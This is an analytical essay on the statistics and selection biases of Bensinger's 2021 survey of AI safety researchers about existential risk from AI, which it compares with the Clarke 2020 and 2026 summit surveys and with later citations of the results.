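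A reader who was surprised by how widely the answers varied suggested that future surveys ask for two numbers, one for what a person concludes from their own reasoning and one for what they believe after also weighing the opinions of others. For example, someone might reach 60% from the arguments, notice that many well-informed colleagues say 10%, and settle on 30%. Bensinger's survey did not specify which number to give, so some of the spread may come from respondents choosing differently. If people have already adjusted towards their colleagues, an average also counts an influential opinion again in the answer of everyone who deferred to it.

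The reader expected the second set of numbers to be closer together. Bensinger replied that answers might also cluster more if he reran the survey and asked people to look at the first results before answering.

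## What the sample can and cannot show

People who cite the survey usually want to know what everyone Bensinger asked believed, what AI safety researchers in general believed, or how dangerous AI is. The 44 replies do not directly record any of these, and inferring each one takes more assumptions than inferring the one before.

### The people who did not reply

Of the 43 people who gave point answers to Question 1, 27 answered above 10% and 16 answered 10% or less. We don't know what point answers the other 74 of the roughly 117 people asked, including one who gave ranges, would have given. The share of everyone asked who would have answered above 10% could therefore be anywhere from 23% (27 of 117, if none of the 74 would have) to 86% (101 of 117, if all of them would have).

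The median has no such limits. The 74 people who did not answer are more than half of the 117 surveyed, so if they had all given the same answer, that answer would be the median, whatever it was.

Those extremes are very unlikely. For most of the 117 people asked to have put the risk above 10%, 32 of the 74 who didn't reply would have to have done so. That is 43% of them, compared with 63% of the people who replied. So most of the people asked put the risk above 10%, unless the two groups differed quite a lot. For the share to reach 80%, the figure in Bensinger's forecast, 67 of the 74 (91%) would have to have put the risk above 10%.

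There is little evidence on whether respondents differed from non-respondents. The steady response rate across the mailing dates can't show whether worried people were more willing to answer than less worried people, which would bias the result.

Bensinger checked whether his own colleagues had replied more than others. MIRI staff were 17 of the 117 people asked (15%) and five of the 27 who named an organisation (19%), where a proportionate number would have been about four. Correcting for this would lower the mean for Question 1 among those 27 by about two percentage points. Leaving out the five gives means of 25% and 35% for the two questions and medians of 15% and 30%, so their answers affect the median for Question 1 somewhat but not the median for Question 2. MIRI staff may have made up a larger share of the replies than these figures suggest, because 17 respondents named no organisation.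 If the five of those 17 who answered above 66% to Question 2 all worked at MIRI, its share would be 10 out of 44, or 23%.

DeepMind is a bigger gap. No respondent named it as an affiliation, so any who worked there are among the same 17 who gave none, and the survey doesn't show what DeepMind's safety researchers thought.

Bensinger himself may also have affected the answers. In *"Existential risk from AI" survey results* he warned that his job at MIRI might have made a difference, and that people who had followed his argument with Carlsmith might have been anchored by it or have wanted to give an answer he would like. He could see the names of respondents who gave them, though he removed the names before publishing the spreadsheet. A wish to please him would push answers up. The effect of anchoring is harder to predict, because the numbers in that argument included Carlsmith's 5% and the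 10% threshold in Bensinger's own forecast, and 10% was the most common answer to Question 1. More than a third of respondents gave 10% or less, which is some evidence against a widespread wish to please him.

### Safety researchers in general

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett ran a similar survey in August 2020, nine months before Bensinger's, and reported it in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021). They wrote to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 (56%) replied. Their list, like Bensinger's, included FHI, MIRI, CHAI and Open Philanthropy. It also included eight other organisations and some independent researchers.

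Clarke posted the figures for total risk in a comment on Bensinger's results. The mean was 23% and the median was 10%. These are lower than Bensinger's figures for Question 2, although Clarke's question was broader. It covered any existential catastrophe, at any date, that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently, including deliberate misuse and wars that AI made possible. Anyone who answered both surveys consistently should have given Clarke the higher number.

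The gap is even wider for misaligned AI alone. Clarke and colleagues also asked respondents to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to divide the probability among five scenarios and an "other" option. The median respondent put a total of 50% on the three scenarios in which misaligned systems take control of the future. Someone who gave the median answer to both questions would put the risk from those three scenarios at about 5%. The median answer to Bensinger's Question 2, which asked about roughly the same risk, was 30%.

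MIRI accounts for part of this difference. Only one of the 43 people who told Clarke and colleagues where they worked was from MIRI. Bensinger calculated that the people in his survey who named an organisation other than MIRI gave a mean answer of about 28% to Question 2 and a median of 26%. That mean is close to Clarke's 23%, but the median is still more than twice Clarke's median.

Bensinger also surveyed people at DeepMind and OpenAI, and some who had recently left OpenAI, whereas Clarke and colleagues did not. This does little to explain Bensinger's higher figures, at least for OpenAI, because the six respondents who named it had the lowest mean of any group on Question 2. The eight organisations that only Clarke and colleagues approached could have lowered their figures. Bensinger thought those organisations had fewer AI researchers and more people who mainly studied something else,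 such as biosecurity. But Clarke and colleagues had tried to reach people who had taken time to form their own views on existential risk from AI, while Bensinger had asked for anyone who did long-term AI research. His respondents may have known more about AI but thought less about forecasting the risk, so it isn't clear which group to trust more.

The two surveys also collected answers differently. Bensinger left a blank, while Clarke and colleagues offered a list of options from 0.0001% to 100%, with fourteen below 10% and only two above 90%. Bensinger argued that so many small options would make a small answer look normal. Respondents could still give a high answer, because the list included every multiple of 5 from 10% upwards, and most of Bensinger's own respondents chose multiples of 5 without being offered them. Any effect would therefore have come from suggestion. It could be large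 or negligible, and measuring it would require giving the two forms to similar people at random.

Clarke added that some people may have read "existential catastrophe" as extinction, despite the definition, and that a future "drastically less" valuable than it could have been sounds more likely. Both effects would make Bensinger's numbers higher than Clarke's even if the respondents held the same views.

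Bensinger also suspected that his results were higher than most published estimates because people with high estimates keep quiet in public, some of them for fear of starting a panic. He had already complained about the fear of sounding alarmist. One reader described a similar effect. After two conversations with people who might have been put off by high numbers, the reader realised they had unintentionally given lower probabilities than usual for AI arriving soon.

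Aird, who kept a database of such estimates, found that Bensinger's results were about the fourth highest of roughly 15. He was not convinced that this was because people understate the risk in public, since anonymous surveys should then give high numbers too, and three earlier ones (the 2008 FHI survey, the one by Grace and colleagues, and Clarke's) had not. The reader answered that 2008 was too long ago and that Grace's AI experts reasoned too differently from people in effective altruism. That leaves Clarke's survey as the one close comparison. Bensinger's idea that people are reluctant to speak in public may explain why named people give low estimates, but it can't explain why his survey and Clarke's disagree, since both were anonymous and covered overlapping organisations. Aird ended up suspecting a mixture of chance, public caution and the influence of Bensinger's name.

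No one has settled which survey was closer to the truth about the field. Clarke and colleagues had a higher response rate and covered more organisations, but Bensinger's open question was less likely to steer respondents. Any figure from 10% to 30% is defensible as the typical view of safety researchers at the time. The earlier survey gives some support to Carlsmith, who had doubted that specialists outside MIRI were as worried as Bensinger believed. Its median for the following 50 years was 5%, the same as Carlsmith's own estimate for 2070, though his covered only power-seeking AI.

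### The risk itself

Even a perfect survey of safety researchers would measure only their beliefs. Three days before Bensinger's survey went out, Max Daniel pointed out in the discussion under Carlsmith's draft that whether those beliefs are good evidence about AI depends on how people come to join the field. Like Carlsmith, he thought worried people are more likely to join, and he argued that anyone who uses safety researchers' opinions as evidence should correct for this selection effect.

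Suppose that the available evidence supports a risk of 10%, and that 1,000 people try to judge it, with some error. Nine hundred of them arrive at 5% and 100 arrive at 55%, so the average is exactly right. If only the 100 go into AI safety, a survey of the field will find 55%. (The numbers are invented.)

Daniel added that the correction might go the other way. Some people may be better at predicting this kind of catastrophe, or quicker to notice warning signs. If the risk is high, they will see it first and join the field early, and the field's estimates will be more accurate than everyone else's. In the example, the 100 would be the people who noticed something the other 900 missed. The survey would find 55% in both cases, so its results can't show which way to correct.

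Bensinger liked the argument but thought it had limits. If the credible range were really 1% to 10%, and 80% of specialists were above it, many of them far above, he would conclude that something was seriously wrong with the field. After the results came out, Ryan Carey, another commenter, compared the safety researchers' figure of about 30% with a group of estimates he put at about 3%, including those from Carlsmith and 80,000 Hours. He thought each side was biased toward its own number, because low estimates protect the reputation of a person or an organisation, and the safety researchers had chosen their work because they were worried.

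The respondents also have a stake in their field's importance. Aird, who had done some AI work himself, acknowledged that a high estimate made his own work seem more valuable. Clarke and colleagues asked what the risk would be if people aligned with effective altruism and related movements did no further work on AI safety and governance. The median estimate rose from 10% to 25%, so respondents evidently thought their community was preventing a good deal of harm.

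The researchers agreed little about what would go wrong, which is a further reason for doubt. Every scenario that Clarke and colleagues offered received 70% or more of the total from at least one respondent, while 89% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least two scenarios. The median respondent rated their confidence at 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. People can reasonably expect trouble without knowing its exact form, but their agreement that a danger exists is weaker evidence if their theories of it are incompatible than if they had all found the same flaw.

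Shah (2021), in *[AN #152]: How we’ve overestimated few-shot learning capabilities*, an issue of his newsletter on alignment research, saw this disagreement as another reason not to take Bensinger's results too seriously. Although he had helped to shape the survey, he called its numbers "ridiculously non-robust" and full of selection biases, and told his readers not to link to it with the words "experts predict 30% chance of doom from AI".

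### How later writers used the results

A copy of the results post lists about forty later posts and comments that link to the survey. In one of them, from April 2023, Bensinger argued that machine learning researchers were far too calm about AI given what they said in surveys. He reported that 91% of researchers working on long-term AI topics at a list of organisations had given a "double-digit" probability to the outcome in Question 2.

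The percentage is correct for the people who replied, as all but four answered 10% or more. But the sentence applied it to researchers at those organisations and did not mention that most of the people asked had not replied. The list included DeepMind, which no respondent had named, and omitted FHI, the organisation they had named most often. Bensinger had also changed the question and the threshold. With the ones he chose in 2021, Question 1 and "more than 10%", the share falls from 91% to 63%.

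He compared the 91% with a result from a mid-2022 survey of AI researchers in general, in which 48% of people who had recently published at either of two leading machine learning conferences gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad long-term outcome, such as human extinction. The difference is what one would expect if worried people choose safety work, although the questions differed. A commenter objected that quoting the 91% without a caveat was like using the beliefs of philosophers of religion, most of whom are theists, to show that most philosophers are theists. The commenter also pointed out that only about 17% of those asked replied to the 2022 survey, so non-response is an even bigger problem there.

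The forum copy of Yudkowsky's March 2023 TIME article, which called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large AI training runs, also links to the survey. Yudkowsky wrote that many researchers who knew these issues well expected that building superhuman AI under anything like current conditions would most likely kill everyone on Earth. Bensinger's results fit this claim only loosely. Eighteen people, arguably "many", answered 50% or more to Question 2, but they were estimating the chance of a drastic loss of value, and the survey didn't ask about extinction separately. It also didn't ask what would happen if someone built superhuman AI under current conditions, and some respondents might have given a higher probability if it had.

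Yudkowsky also wrote that many researchers working on these systems thought the world was heading for catastrophe, and that more of them would say so in private than in public. A survey with anonymised results is a sensible way to check such a claim, and this one provides a little evidence against it. None of the six people who named OpenAI gave an answer above 30% to Question 2. But this was a small group at one company, surveyed two years before the article.

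In August 2025, *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* reprinted both survey questions in an appendix, without the results, as an attempt at something more nuanced than a single probability of doom. It called for people to at least separate the risk of building superintelligence soon, with present techniques, from the risk overall. Bensinger's questions don't make this distinction, since both ask about the future as a whole, including the chance that nobody builds such a system.

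### The 2026 survey

In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small conference for leaders in the field, asked attendees to estimate the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to have their answers published, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and nine people said 70% or more.

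The organisers noted that the sample probably leaned towards people who were already worried. One critic objected that the organisers had chosen the summit's guests partly for agreeing with one cluster of ideas, given them memos by prominent proponents of those ideas, and then reported that leaders in the field agreed. The critic thought the guests represented perhaps 30% of thinking about AI safety. An organiser accepted that the event selected for concern about existential risk, but replied that many attendees had probably answered before they read the memos. Another commenter listed groups outside that cluster, including MIRI, campaigners for a pause in AI development and academic machine learning researchers, and doubted that everyone at so large a gathering was a leader.

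Selection may also affect views about timing, because people who think AGI is far away have less reason to make AI safety their career. Half of the attendees gave a year between 2031 and 2036 for an even chance of AGI, defined as AI able to automate more than 90% of jobs. In a survey in autumn 2023, 2,778 AI researchers estimated when machines would be able to do all tasks or occupations. By one commenter's reading of that survey's charts, the middle half of the answers ran from about 2045 to beyond 2120. The 2023 survey's stricter definition explains some of the difference, but probably not most of it.

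Whether concern seems to have risen or fallen depends on which earlier survey the 2026 one is compared with. The 2026 figure of 25% is slightly below Bensinger's 30% for Question 2 in 2021, but more than double Clarke's 10% in 2020. The 2026 question also had a deadline, which the other two did not, and it covered causes other than AI. One attendee's answer came mostly from catastrophes such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. Others did not think that permanent disempowerment had to be bad, so their answers may include futures that Bensinger's respondents would not have counted.

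Measuring a change in opinion would require asking the same people the same questions again. When a reader asked Bensinger in 2021 whether he or MIRI planned more such surveys, he said this one was a one-off.
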